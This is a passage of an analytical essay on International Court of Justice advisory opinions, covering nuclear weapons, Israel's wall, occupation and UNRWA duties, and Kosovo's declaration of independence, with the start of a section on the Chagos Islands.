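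On the day states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they would never join it and that it would not change their legal obligations. A treaty cannot bind a state that rejects it, so they were right that the TPNW gave them no new duties. But they remained bound by Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which all three had already agreed.

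Some nuclear doctrines use language that resembles the Court's. The United Kingdom says it would consider using its weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", but this includes defending its NATO allies and does not require that any state's survival be at stake. Russia's doctrine once allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the state's existence. In November 2024 Russia lowered the threshold to a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The opinion did not prevent this change, whether or not it had ever restrained Russian doctrine.

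The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the 1980s. In January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated it at 12,241, almost nine-tenths of them American or Russian. The decline began with American and Soviet agreements and unilateral withdrawals between 1987 and 1991, before the General Assembly asked the Court for its opinion. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the president of the General Assembly still put the total at more than 12,000 and expected arsenals to grow. New START had expired that February, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The United Kingdom raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021.

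### What would have happened without the opinion

The yearly resolution exists because of the opinion, which also gave the phrase "bring to a conclusion" its present legal role. Before 1996, a government accusing the nuclear powers of breaking Article VI had to defend its own reading of a vague sentence. Since then, it has been able to cite a unanimous Court that included American, British, French, Russian and Chinese judges.

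Whether the opinion led to the TPNW is harder to judge. IPPNW's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) attributes the 2016 resolution, and so the treaty, to the absence of a ban in 1996 and the duty in Article VI. But IPPNW helped to bring about the opinion, and the resolution came twenty years later. The Japan News' *Second Meeting of Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Begins* (2023) attributes the treaty to frustration with the nuclear powers for not disarming as the NPT requires, which could have arisen without the opinion. Campaigners also had a model in the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which states had negotiated without the main military powers.

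A ban treaty would probably have come about without the opinion, though perhaps later and with a less confident preamble. The opinion made the treaty easier to defend as a way of carrying out the NPT, and speakers at the 2026 conference still presented it that way, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

There is no comparable sign that the opinion reduced an arsenal or brought a nuclear-armed state into negotiations. The General Assembly obtained a statement of the duty without those states' consent to the Court's jurisdiction, but negotiating a disarmament treaty requires their consent. In 1950 three governments frustrated an advisory opinion by refusing to appoint commissioners. The nuclear-armed states have found it easier to avoid acting on the 1996 opinion, because the Court set no deadline or procedure. They can say that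 they accept the duty to negotiate while disputing when conditions will be right.

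## Three opinions on Israel and the Palestinian territories, 2004–2025

The request on nuclear weapons named no state, so nobody could call it a way to sue one without its consent. The General Assembly's three requests about the Palestinian territories all concerned the conduct of Israel, which had ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985. The Court answered all three requests despite Israel's objections.

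### The wall, July 2004

In the early 2000s, after a rise in attacks on its civilians, Israel began building a barrier of fences, ditches and concrete. Much of it ran beyond the 1949 armistice line, known as the Green Line, in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Israel has occupied since 1967. In December 2003 the Assembly asked the Court what "legal consequences" followed from building the wall there. The question did not cover the parts on Israel's side of the line.

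Israel filed a written statement arguing that the Court should not answer, and stayed away from the hearings. According to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), Israel called the wall one part of a wider dispute over terrorism, security, borders, settlements and Jerusalem. It said that the two sides had repeatedly agreed to settle that dispute by negotiation, and that it had never consented to let judges settle it. It cited the 1923 refusal to give an opinion in the Eastern Carelia case.

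The Court acknowledged that Israel and Palestine disagreed radically about the law, but it would not treat the subject as "only a bilateral matter", because the UN is responsible for international peace and had dealt with Palestine since 1947. Britain was then giving up its League of Nations mandate, and the General Assembly recommended partition. The Assembly claimed "a permanent responsibility towards the question of Palestine" until it was resolved. In the Western Sahara case, the Court had traced the controversy to debates in the Assembly. Here it relied on the UN's long involvement, which is a looser connection, because the dispute over the wall began in the territory and not in the Assembly.

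By fourteen votes to one, the Court found that building the wall in occupied territory violated international law. The route took in many Israeli settlements and risked becoming a permanent border, which the Court thought would amount to annexation in practice. It found that the wall severely impeded the Palestinians' right to self-determination and breached the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians under occupation, and the older Hague Regulations. The Court said Israel had to stop building, take down the parts in occupied territory and compensate the people whose land it had seized.

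Some of the rules the Court applied make exceptions for military needs. An occupier may destroy property, for example, if military operations make that "absolutely necessary". The Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on moving an occupier's own civilians into occupied territory has no such exception. The Court said it was "not convinced" that the wall's route was necessary for Israel's security.

### Self-defence and the missing facts

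Israel had told the UN that the wall was an act of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. The Court rejected this argument in one short paragraph, for two reasons. It described Article 51 as covering an armed attack "by one State against another State", and Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state. The attacks also came from territory that Israel controlled, so the Court thought that Israel could not rely on the resolutions in which the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

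Neither reason is strong. As Judge Higgins pointed out in her separate opinion, Article 51 does not say that the attacker must be a state. She also could not see why an occupier should lose the right to defend its civilians at home when the attacks come from territory it occupies. The Court had treated Palestine as enough of an international entity to take part in the proceedings but not to commit an armed attack, which Higgins called "formalism of an unevenhanded sort".

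She still voted that the wall was illegal. She doubted that building a wall counts as self-defence, since it involves no force. Even if it does, self-defence has to be necessary and proportionate, and nobody had explained why Israel needed this particular route, given the hardship it caused. This reasoning would have been a better ground for the Court's conclusion, because it leaves open whether the right of self-defence applies against armed groups.

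The Court considered whether Israel could plead necessity, which excuses breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests. It accepted that Israel had a right, "and indeed the duty", to protect its citizens by lawful means.

Judge Thomas Buergenthal of the United States cast the only vote against answering. He objected that the Court had condemned the whole wall inside the occupied territory without the necessary facts. He did not claim that the wall was legal, and he agreed that the Fourth Geneva Convention applied and that the settlements violated it. To decide whether security justified a given stretch, he wrote, the Court had to examine the attacks, the terrain and the defensive purpose of that stretch. The UN's dossier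 barely touched on the attacks. The Court said it was not convinced that security justified the wall's route, but in his view it never showed why.

Buergenthal argued that the Court could not count it against Israel that it held the missing information and chose not to supply it. In a lawsuit each side must prove its claims, but an advisory proceeding has no parties, so Israel had no duty to produce evidence. That is a fair account of the procedure. He also accepted, however, that any segment built to protect settlements was automatically unlawful, because the rule against settlements has no security exception. The missing facts therefore undermine the Court's finding about the wall as a whole, but not its finding about those segments.

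### The occupation as a whole, July 2024

In December 2022 the Assembly asked two much broader questions. The first was what legal consequences arose from Israel's "prolonged occupation, settlement and annexation" and from its discriminatory laws. The second was how these policies affected the legal status of the occupation, and what legal consequences that status had for other states and the UN.

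Objectors repeated the argument about consent. They also argued that the questions assumed Israel's guilt, that an opinion would disrupt the negotiations under the Oslo Accords of 1993 and 1995, and that the Court would have to investigate decades of events. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), the Court replied that it would judge for itself whether the policies were lawful, and would not guess at the effect on negotiations. It had submissions from more than 50 states and organisations, and it needed to establish only the main features of Israel's policies, not what had happened in particular incidents. The Court did not consider Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

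The Court found that Israel's settlement policy was illegal and that Israel had annexed large parts of the territory. It relied on the wall, the roads and other works serving the settlements, the use of natural resources and the extension of Israeli law, and it thought Israel meant all of these to last indefinitely. It also found systemic discrimination against Palestinians and a breach of their right to self-determination.

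The Court then had to decide whether Israel's unlawful policies made the occupation itself unlawful. The law of occupation regulates how an occupier behaves but does not forbid occupation, so an army that mistreats the population does not have to leave for that reason. The Court therefore turned to the rules on the use of force, which forbid a state to acquire territory by force. It found that Israel's presence had become illegal because Israel was using the occupation to annex land and block Palestinian self-determination. The Court held by eleven votes to four that Israel must end its presence "as rapidly as possible", and by fourteen to one that it must stop new settlement activity, remove all settlers and make reparation.

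The Court gave little attention to Israel's security. It said that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force, and that the Oslo Accords do not let Israel annex land or stay permanently for its security. Both statements are correct, but they leave open whether Israel could keep troops in the territory, without annexing it, until someone offered security guarantees.

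Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu voted against the two findings on Israel's presence and explained why in a joint opinion. They agreed that Israel had annexed land and broken humanitarian and human rights law. In their view the wrongful act was the annexation, not the occupation, which has to end once the occupier's security no longer requires it. They thought that a complete withdrawal without any guarantee would expose Israel to substantial threats. They also complained that the Court had largely ignored the negotiating framework, which ties Palestinian statehood to security for both sides.

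Judges Nolte and Cleveland, who voted with the majority, gave the best answer. They accepted that Israel faced real threats and that self-defence might justify an occupation. But they argued that self-defence can never justify taking territory, so an occupier loses that justification once it uses the occupation to annex land. This argument fills the gap in the Court's reasoning for the West Bank and East Jerusalem. It doesn't work for Gaza, as Cleveland conceded in her own opinion, because the Court had not found that Israel was settling or annexing Gaza.

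Vice-President Sebutinde of Uganda was the only judge to vote against every part of the operative paragraph except jurisdiction. She called the opinion a one-sided "forensic audit" of Israel that left out the history and lacked reliable information. She thought it bypassed both the need for Israel's consent and the agreed negotiations. Some judges in the majority had related concerns. Judge Nolte wrote that the Court should have engaged visibly with official Israeli sources, and that other proceedings would have to establish Israel's responsibility for specific acts. Judge Iwasawa took "as rapidly as possible" to mean that Israel did not have to withdraw all its forces immediately and unconditionally.

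### Duties towards the UN, October 2025

The 2025 opinion arose from a dispute between Israel and the UN. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had worked in the West Bank and Gaza since 1967 under an agreement with Israel. In January 2024 Israel alleged that some UNRWA employees had taken part in the Hamas attack. In October 2024 its parliament passed two laws to end the agency's operations, and the government then declared the 1967 agreement terminated. That December the Assembly asked the Court what duties Israel had, as occupier and as a UN member, towards the UN, other organisations and third states working in the Palestinian territories. The request passed with 137 states in favour, according to AURDIP's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel’s Obligations* (2025).

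One new objection was that the answer might prejudge South Africa's pending lawsuit against Israel under the Genocide Convention. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025), the Court replied that it was identifying duties under the law of occupation and the UN Charter, whereas the lawsuit was about whether Israel had committed genocide. It added that the parties to the lawsuit could still argue their facts in full. The Assembly had also not asked about the consequences of a breach, so the Court did not decide whether Israel had broken its duties.

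The Court nevertheless noted that Israel had let no aid into Gaza from 2 March to 18 May 2025, and that at least 531 aid workers, 360 of them UNRWA employees, had died there between October 2023 and August 2025. It held that Israel's duties as an occupier had increased significantly since October 2023 because its control over Gaza had increased. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupier to agree to relief schemes and help them operate if the population lacks supplies. The Court found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that Hamas members made up a significant part of UNRWA's staff.

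The Court also dealt with security more clearly in 2025 than in 2024. It said that a state's security interests are "not a free-standing exception" to humanitarian law, so Israel had to identify a specific rule that allowed for them and apply it in good faith. This reasoning would help in any dispute in which a government cites security in general terms, but governments can still rely on the exceptions written into the rules.

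Most of the 2025 opinion rests on treaties that Israel had joined, though it had refused to let the Court interpret them. These are the Fourth Geneva Convention, the main human rights covenants, the UN Charter and the convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. Middle East Eye reported that the Court voted ten to one that Israel must cooperate in good faith with the UN, including UNRWA, and respect its immunities under the Charter and that convention. For the rest, the Court relied on customary law, drawn from the Hague Regulations and from parts of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that Israel has not joined. Israel has long disputed that the Fourth Geneva Convention formally applies to these territories, although it says it follows the humanitarian provisions.

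### What other states must do

In 2004 and 2024 the Court also set out what all other states must do. It found that Israel had breached obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. In 2004 it therefore concluded, by thirteen votes to two, that no state may recognise the situation created by the wall or help to maintain it. The parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must also try to ensure that Israel complies with the Convention.

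Judge Pieter Kooijmans of the Netherlands joined Buergenthal in opposing this part. He wrote that the Assembly had not asked for it, and that when the Court set out similar duties over Namibia in 1971, it was explaining a Security Council decision. There was no such decision here. Higgins voted for the duties but rejected the reasoning. She argued that the *erga omnes* idea determines who may complain about a breach and imposes no duties on anyone else. She thought it self-evident that states should not recognise or support an illegal situation, so no further theory was needed. Her account is simpler and makes the duty less dependent on a doctrine whose limits are unsettled.

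In 2024 the Court applied the duties to the whole occupation, by twelve votes to three, and extended them to the UN. Tomka did not consider the occupation itself unlawful, but he voted for the duties because he thought states should not assist annexation. The Court also said states must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, as the Security Council had urged in 2016. It said they must avoid trade that would entrench the occupation and take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain it.

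The duty not to help maintain the occupation is fairly precise about goods from settlements but much less so about weapons, because a government can argue that arms sold to Israel for its defence do not do this. The Court's president, Nawaf Salam of Lebanon, thought that the duty ruled out any unconditional financial, economic, military or technological aid to Israel, but he wrote this in his own declaration, not in the Court's opinion.

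The Assembly adopted a resolution after each opinion:

| Date | Main demand | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Israel should comply with the opinion on the wall | 150 | 6 | 10 |
| September 2024 | Israel should end its presence within twelve months | 124 | 14 | 43 |
| December 2025 | Israel should cooperate with the UN and allow aid | 139 | 12 | 19 |

The figures for 2025 come from the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel’s Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA* (2025). The 2024 resolution went further than the opinion it was meant to carry out. The Court set no date for withdrawal and did not mention weapons in its operative paragraph, but the Assembly added a deadline and called on states to stop supplying arms where there were reasonable grounds to suspect that Israel might use them in the territory. These additions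 probably explain part of the drop in support.

### The wall's route and Israel's own judges

Israel did not take down the wall. The International Court of Justice noted in 2024 that Israel had continued to build it after the 2004 opinion, and that the settlements had continued to grow. By 2023 about 465,000 settlers lived in the West Bank and 230,000 in East Jerusalem.

Israel changed the wall's route, mainly because of its own Supreme Court. On 30 June 2004, nine days before the opinion, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the village of Beit Sourik that the army could build a barrier for security, but that the harm to residents had to be proportionate. It struck down about 30 kilometres of the route, most of the stretch under review. The government revised the route in February 2005. The 2003 route would have left almost 17 per cent of the West Bank between the wall and the Green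 Line, and later versions reduced that to roughly a tenth.

Israel's Supreme Court discussed the opinion directly in September 2005, in a case about an enclave around the settlement of Alfei Menashe. The judges said they would give it due weight, but that the Court in The Hague had reached its conclusion without the security evidence available to them. They ordered the government to reconsider the enclave, and held that the army could lawfully build a barrier to protect settlers. In 2007 they ordered another change at the village of Bil'in. Buergenthal had wanted this kind of segment-by-segment review, although he would not have accepted the ruling on protecting settlers.

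The opinion may have put some pressure on the Israeli judges, who knew that governments abroad were comparing the two courts. But Beit Sourik came before the opinion and already contained the test they used afterwards.

### Arms, trade and lawsuits abroad

The 2024 opinion has affected trade more than arms. For years the Irish government had said EU law stopped it from banning settlement goods. In October 2024 it said the opinion had changed the legal position, and in June 2025 it published a draft ban. The ethics council that advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund adopted a stricter policy because of the opinion, and in December 2024 the fund sold its shares in Bezeq, an Israeli telecoms company that serves settlements. These are the clearest cases in which an institution gave the opinion as its reason for changing policy.

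Slovenia banned imports from settlements in August 2025 and Spain did so in September. Both bans are in line with the Court's opinion, but they came more than a year after it and amid great public anger over Gaza, which better explains their timing. Settlement goods are in any case a small part of Israel's exports.

Decisions to restrict arms exports to Israel had legal grounds other than the opinion. A Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel in February 2024, five months before the opinion. The United Kingdom suspended about 30 of its 350 licences for arms exports to Israel in September 2024 because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the equipment to violate humanitarian law in Gaza. Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza in August 2025, after Israel decided to take Gaza City, and lifted the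 restriction that November after a ceasefire.

Campaigners have also tried to enforce the duties of third states in national courts, and have mostly lost. In 2009 English judges refused to hear a claim by Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, that Britain was neglecting the duties the Court had set out in 2004, because they were unwilling to rule on foreign policy and on Israel's conduct. In December 2024 a Dutch court rejected a broader claim by ten organisations seeking a ban on arms exports and on trade with the settlements. In June 2025 the High Court in London dismissed Al-Haq's challenge to British exports of F-35 parts. Such claims usually fail because a duty not to assist leaves governments to decide what counts as assistance, and judges hesitate to make that decision themselves.

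An opinion has more influence when a court needs it to interpret a rule that already binds the parties. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that shops must label food from Israeli settlements as such, and cited the 2004 opinion's finding that the settlements violate humanitarian law. The duty to label came from an EU regulation, so the opinion itself did not have to be binding.

### The position in 2026

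The Assembly's deadline for withdrawal passed in September 2025. A month earlier, Israel had given final approval to about 3,400 homes in the E1 area east of Jerusalem, which would largely cut the West Bank in two. As of late 2026 the occupation continues, and no Israeli government has accepted that the opinion requires Israel to withdraw.

Israeli troops pulled back from part of Gaza under the US-brokered ceasefire of October 2025. That November the Security Council endorsed the American plan in a resolution that does not mention the Court. Israel also rejected the opinion on the UN. In January 2026 its crews began demolishing buildings at UNRWA's headquarters in East Jerusalem, although the General Assembly had just extended the agency's mandate to 2029.

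### Whether the Assembly needed the advice

Critics say the Court decided Israel's dispute with the Palestinians without Israel's consent. In 2004 the Court replied that the General Assembly needed legal advice for its own work, so answering did not circumvent the consent principle. In 2024 it again relied on the Assembly's role in the question of Palestine. Consent was not among the objections it discussed in 2025.

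Higgins questioned this reply in 2004. In the Western Sahara case the Court had stressed that the Assembly did not want an opinion in order to use its powers over the dispute afterwards. In the wall case, she wrote, the Assembly did want one for that purpose, and many participants said so openly. The Court did not discuss the point, and in her view its opinion "essentially revises, rather than applies, the existing case law". She also noted that the Assembly had declared the wall illegal two months before it requested the opinion. The Assembly was hardly in doubt about the law and wanted a court to confirm its position, as the sponsors of the nuclear weapons request had.

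The events of 2024 support her reading. Within two months of the opinion, the Assembly had used it to set a deadline for Israel and list measures for other states to take. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and it had dealt with Palestine almost every year since 1947. If the consent principle barred it from asking about the law there, any government in a long enough conflict could stop the UN from getting legal advice on one of its main subjects.

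The Court's phrase "only a bilateral matter" implies that the matter is partly bilateral, so Israel has a good argument that the Court ruled on Israel's rights in a dispute Israel never agreed to submit. Israel's argument that the Court settled the dispute is much weaker, because borders, refugees and security arrangements remain open and Israel has not treated any of the opinions as binding.

The 2025 opinion concerned the UN's own staff and buildings and an agreement that Israel had just ended, so the UN needed to know its rights. Israel's consent is also less of a problem in this case, because the convention on the UN's immunities, which Israel joined in 1949, provides for advisory opinions on disputes between the UN and a member state.

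## Kosovo, 2010: a narrow question and a narrow answer

Israel objected to all three requests about its conduct in the Palestinian territories. Serbia, by contrast, wanted the Kosovo opinion. It hoped the International Court of Justice would find that Kosovo, its former province, had broken international law by declaring independence. On 22 July 2010 the Court found that the declaration had not violated international law. It reached that answer in large part because of the question Serbia had drafted.

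Most people in Kosovo are ethnic Albanians, and Serbia removed the province's autonomy in 1989. In June 1999, after a war and a NATO bombing campaign, the Security Council placed Kosovo under UN administration in resolution 1244. Talks on its final status failed, and the UN's envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, concluded in March 2007 that supervised independence was the only viable option, as the United Kingdom (2009) recounted in its written statement to the Court. The Council could not agree on his plan, and Kosovo's leaders declared independence on 17 February 2008.

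Serbia could not sue Kosovo at the Court, because only states can be parties to a contentious case and Serbia denied that Kosovo was a state. An advisory opinion avoided that problem.

### Why Serbia chose those words

Serbia alone sponsored the request, which was for an opinion on whether "the unilateral declaration of independence by the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was "in accordance with international law". The question did not cover whether Kosovo had become a state, whether other governments could lawfully recognise it, or whether its people had a right to secede.

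Serbia made these omissions partly to win votes. At the UN General Assembly's *22nd plenary meeting* (2008), its foreign minister, Vuk Jeremić, called his text the "lowest common denominator" of members' positions and said it needed no additions. A government could vote for it without taking sides on Kosovo's status. Costa Rica had already recognised Kosovo but voted in favour, saying an opinion would bring clarity. The request passed on 8 October 2008 by 77 votes to 6, with 74 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the United Kingdom and France abstained.

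Crawford (2009), in *Declarations of Independence under International Law*, his argument to the Court as counsel for the United Kingdom, called the focus on the declaration "a sleight of hand". He thought Serbia wanted the judges to condemn a single act on a single day, so that it could then argue that everything built on that act, including recognition by other states, was unlawful too. This focus would also exclude the events after 17 February 2008, which he considered essential to any judgment about Kosovo.

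The British ambassador suspected a simpler motive, to slow recognition. Forty-eight states recognised Kosovo in the eight months before the vote, and only about 20 more did so in the 21 months between the vote and the opinion. The pending case may have given undecided governments a reason to wait, but the pace would probably have dropped anyway because Kosovo's closest supporters had acted first.

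Finally, Serbia built a legal argument into the question by attributing the declaration to the Provisional Institutions. These were the parliament, president and government that the UN administration had created in 2001, and they had no power to declare independence. If the Court accepted that they had issued the declaration, Serbia would nearly have won. According to Crawford, the United Kingdom and others told Serbia that it was asking the wrong question, but it insisted on the wording.

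### The objection that the matter belonged to the Security Council

The Court agreed unanimously that it had jurisdiction, but it voted only nine to five to answer the question. This time the difficulty was the Security Council's role rather than state consent. The five judges objected that the Council, which had been managing Kosovo for a decade, had not asked for advice.

Skotnikov, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, called the situation anomalous because the Court could not answer the General Assembly without deciding whether the declaration breached arrangements made by the Security Council. In the Namibia case, the Council had asked about its own decisions. Tomka (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Tomka, Vice President*, thought that the Assembly lacked a sufficient interest and that an answer would prejudice the Council's powers.

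According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010), the majority thought the General Assembly had enough of a role in Kosovo to ask for the opinion. The Assembly had adopted six resolutions on human rights there between 1995 and 1999, and it approved the UN mission's budget every year. As in the wall case, Article 12 of the Charter did not prevent the Assembly from asking. The Court also said it had often interpreted the decisions of the UN's political organs.

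The dissenters had a fair point about the Assembly's interest, since the Court acknowledged that only the Council had discussed the declaration before the request. But their approach would have let any permanent member protect an ally by vetoing a request for advice as well as a decision in the Council. By answering, the Court confirmed that the Assembly can get round that veto, just as it can get round a state's refusal to litigate.

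### How the Court reached its answer

The Court said the question was clear and it saw no reason to reformulate it. It then interpreted the question in two ways that decided the case.

In paragraph 56 the Court held that whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with" international law depended on whether international law prohibited it. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Kosovo had a right to make the declaration. They noted that an act may break no rule without being the exercise of a right.

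The Court also refused to accept Serbia's description of who had issued the declaration. This disputed fact could affect the answer, so the Court would not let the General Assembly settle it, and it did not think the Assembly had meant to. Serbia's title for the agenda item had mentioned only "the declaration of independence of Kosovo", and nobody in the debate had discussed who had issued it.

The judges then looked for a prohibition in general international law. Many peoples had declared independence since the eighteenth century, often against fierce opposition from the state they were leaving, and state practice did not suggest that issuing such a declaration was unlawful. Serbia's supporters relied on territorial integrity, but the Court held that this principle applies only to relations between states. The Security Council had condemned some declarations, including those of Southern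 Rhodesia in 1965 and northern Cyprus in 1983. The Court considered these illegal because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave violations, not because they were unilateral.

Crawford had made the same argument with a joke. He told the judges, "I hereby declare the independence of South Australia," and asked whether he had just committed an internationally wrongful act. He meant that a declaration is only words, and that the law becomes involved through what follows, above all other states' responses.

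On the special rules for Kosovo, the Court found that resolution 1244 set up an interim administration and did not determine the territory's final status or forbid a declaration. When the Security Council wanted to determine the outcome of a conflict, it did so expressly, as it had for Cyprus in the same month. The UN's regulations did limit the Provisional Institutions, so it became crucial whether those institutions had issued the declaration.

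The Court concluded that the authors had acted as "representatives of the people of Kosovo outside the framework of the interim administration". It gave several reasons:

- They called themselves the democratically elected leaders of their people, and the original Albanian text did not attribute the declaration to Kosovo's parliament.
- Kosovo's president signed it, although he was not a member of parliament.
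- They did not send it to the UN's representative for official publication, as they would have done with a law.
- The representative had previously annulled acts that exceeded the institutions' powers, but he took no action against this one.

Because those who issued the declaration had not acted as the Provisional Institutions, the limits on those institutions did not apply to them. The Court held by ten votes to four that the declaration did not violate international law. Judge Keith of New Zealand voted with the majority, although he had opposed answering the question.

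Tomka thought the finding about the declaration's authors had no basis in the facts. Bennouna (2010), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, objected that on this reasoning people could escape the law simply by placing themselves outside it. This is the most serious weakness in the Court's opinion. A public body that exceeds its powers does not usually stop being that body, and the same people meeting in the same chamber went on to govern Kosovo. The Court's evidence shows that they did not claim to be using powers the UN had given them, but it does not fully explain why the limits on those powers stopped binding them.

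### "Not prohibited" and "lawful"

Judge Bruno Simma of Germany voted with the majority but criticised its method. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) argues that the phrase "in accordance with" is broad enough to require examining rules that permit as well as rules that prohibit. Many participants, including those who had issued Kosovo's declaration of independence, had relied on self-determination or on remedial secession, the theory that a severely oppressed people may break away. The Court declined to consider either argument.

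Simma objected more broadly that the Court had revived the Lotus presumption, under which states may do whatever no rule forbids. He called this "an old, tired view of international law". An act that no rule prohibits may be merely tolerated, or permissible, or even desirable, and a court that asks only about prohibition treats all of these alike. He noted that on the Court's approach, even a clearly recognised right to declare independence would not have changed the answer.

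He also thought international law could be deliberately silent on a subject. A finding of neutrality is a definite answer that the law leaves the act unregulated, unlike the *non liquet* in the nuclear weapons opinion. Crawford had similarly described secession as "a legally neutral act" whose consequences international law regulates.

Simma was right that the opinion told governments very little about whether Kosovo's independence was justified. His charge that the Court confused "not prohibited" with "lawful" is weaker, because the judges expressly distinguished between breaking no rule and exercising a right. They also had reason to be cautious. The participants disagreed radically about remedial secession, and trying to settle it might have split the Court, as the question of extreme self-defence had in 1996.

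In other cases too, a government can truthfully report that the Court found no violation, and listeners will often take this to mean that the Court approved.

### What Serbia got, and what came after

Before the opinion, Serbia could say that the declaration was illegal and that no court had ruled otherwise. Afterwards it had to argue that the Court had left the important issues open. That was true, because the judges had not said whether Kosovo was a state or whether recognising it was lawful, but it was a much weaker argument than the one Serbia had hoped to make.

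Within a week Serbia submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly condemning unilateral secession. Under pressure from the European Union, which it wanted to join, Serbia replaced the draft with a text co-sponsored by the EU's 27 members. The Assembly adopted this text without a vote in September 2010, acknowledging the opinion and welcoming the EU's offer to host talks. According to the United Nations, a speaker at that meeting warned that the Assembly must not "give a green light" to unilateral declarations elsewhere.

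Talks between Serbia and Kosovo began in March 2011 and led to an agreement in April 2013 on policing, courts and local government in Kosovo's mainly Serb north. The EU's influence over two governments that hoped to join it explains the talks and the agreement better than the opinion does, although the opinion removed Serbia's main legal alternative to negotiating. Few states recognised Kosovo in the months after the opinion. Kosovo now claims well over 100 recognitions, some of which Serbia disputes, and Russia can veto Kosovo's admission to the UN.

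In 2008 the United States warned that separatists might seize on the Court's language. In March 2014 Crimea's parliament cited the Kosovo case when it declared independence from Ukraine. President Putin quoted the Court's statements when Russia annexed the peninsula a week later, although Russia had argued before the Court in 2009 that Kosovo's declaration was unlawful. He ignored the opinion's exception for declarations connected with unlawful force, even though Russian troops had already taken control of Crimea.

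### When the Court restates a question

The International Court of Justice normally answers the question it receives. In its Kosovo opinion, it listed three situations in which it or its predecessor had departed from the wording or clarified it. In 1928 the earlier court found a question about an agreement between Greece and Turkey badly formulated, in 1980 a question did not reflect the "legal questions really in issue", and in 1982 a question was unclear.

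When the Court restates a question, the body that asked it may not get a direct answer, as happened in 1980. After Egypt made peace with Israel, Arab governments wanted the World Health Organization to move its regional office out of Alexandria. The World Health Assembly asked whether a clause on two years' notice in a 1951 agreement applied to the move. The Court decided that the real question was which legal rules governed a transfer. It answered that the WHO and Egypt had to consult each other, negotiate in good faith and allow a reasonable period for the move. This was probably more useful than a ruling on one clause, but neither side got a yes or no to the Assembly's question.

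A literal reading keeps the subject within the limits that the sponsors chose, but the judges may then have no reason to reach the point that matters to the sponsors. Serbia was hurt by both literal and loose reading. The Court kept to the narrow subject, which excluded statehood and recognition, but dropped the question's description of who had declared independence, the wording that helped Serbia most. Sponsors therefore cannot rely on the Court to accept a disputed fact written into a question, and it may well decline to consider whatever they leave out.

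### Three ways to ask

The form of a question also affects what happens when the law is silent:

| Form | Example | What the Court has to decide | If it finds no clear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permitted? | Nuclear weapons, 1996 | Whether the act needs authorisation or only the absence of a ban | The answer depends on a presumption, which the Court declined to choose |
| Is it in accordance with international law? | Kosovo, 2010 | Whether a rule prohibits the act | The act breaks no rule |
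| What are the legal consequences? | The wall, 2004 | Whether the act is unlawful and, if so, who must do what | There may be no consequences to set out |

Asking whether an act is "permitted" gave its opponents little advantage in 1996, although that wording seems to suit them best. Asking whether an act is "in accordance with international law" sounds neutral and attracts votes, but since 2010 that wording has favoured whoever performed the act. Sponsors should use it only if they can point to a specific prohibition.

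Asking for "legal consequences" gives the Court the widest scope. The judges must first decide whether the conduct is lawful, and can then set out duties for other states and the UN, as they did over the Palestinian territories. But critics can object that the question's sponsors have assumed the conduct is unlawful, and the sponsors have less control over how far the answer goes.

That loss of control could have hurt Serbia. If it had asked for the legal consequences of the declaration, it would have invited the Court to rule on statehood and recognition when dozens of governments had already recognised Kosovo. Asking whether Kosovo had a right to secede might have served Serbia better. Canada's Supreme Court had considered such a question about Quebec in 1998 and found no right, and Crawford told the judges that none exists "except in extreme cases". But Kosovo, because of the repression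 there in the 1990s, had a far stronger claim than Quebec to be an extreme case. If the Court had accepted that claim, Serbia would have lost on the right to secede as well as on the declaration.

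## The Chagos Islands, 2017–2026: from an opinion to an agreement

Serbia asked a narrow question about Kosovo and got an answer it could not use. Mauritius also left its main concern, sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, out of the questions that the General Assembly sent to the International Court of Justice in June 2017. The United Kingdom, which governs the islands, had refused for years to let any court decide who owns them. In February 2019 the Court found that the United Kingdom had to end its administration of the islands, and in May 2025 the two governments signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty. By late 2026 the treaty was still not in force, because the United States had come to oppose it.

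### How the islands became a base

The Chagos Islands lie in the Indian Ocean, about 2,200 kilometres north-east of Mauritius. The United Kingdom governed them as part of its colony of Mauritius until 1965. In 1964, the United States expressed interest in military facilities on Diego Garcia, the largest island, and the British government decided to separate the islands from Mauritius before granting it independence.

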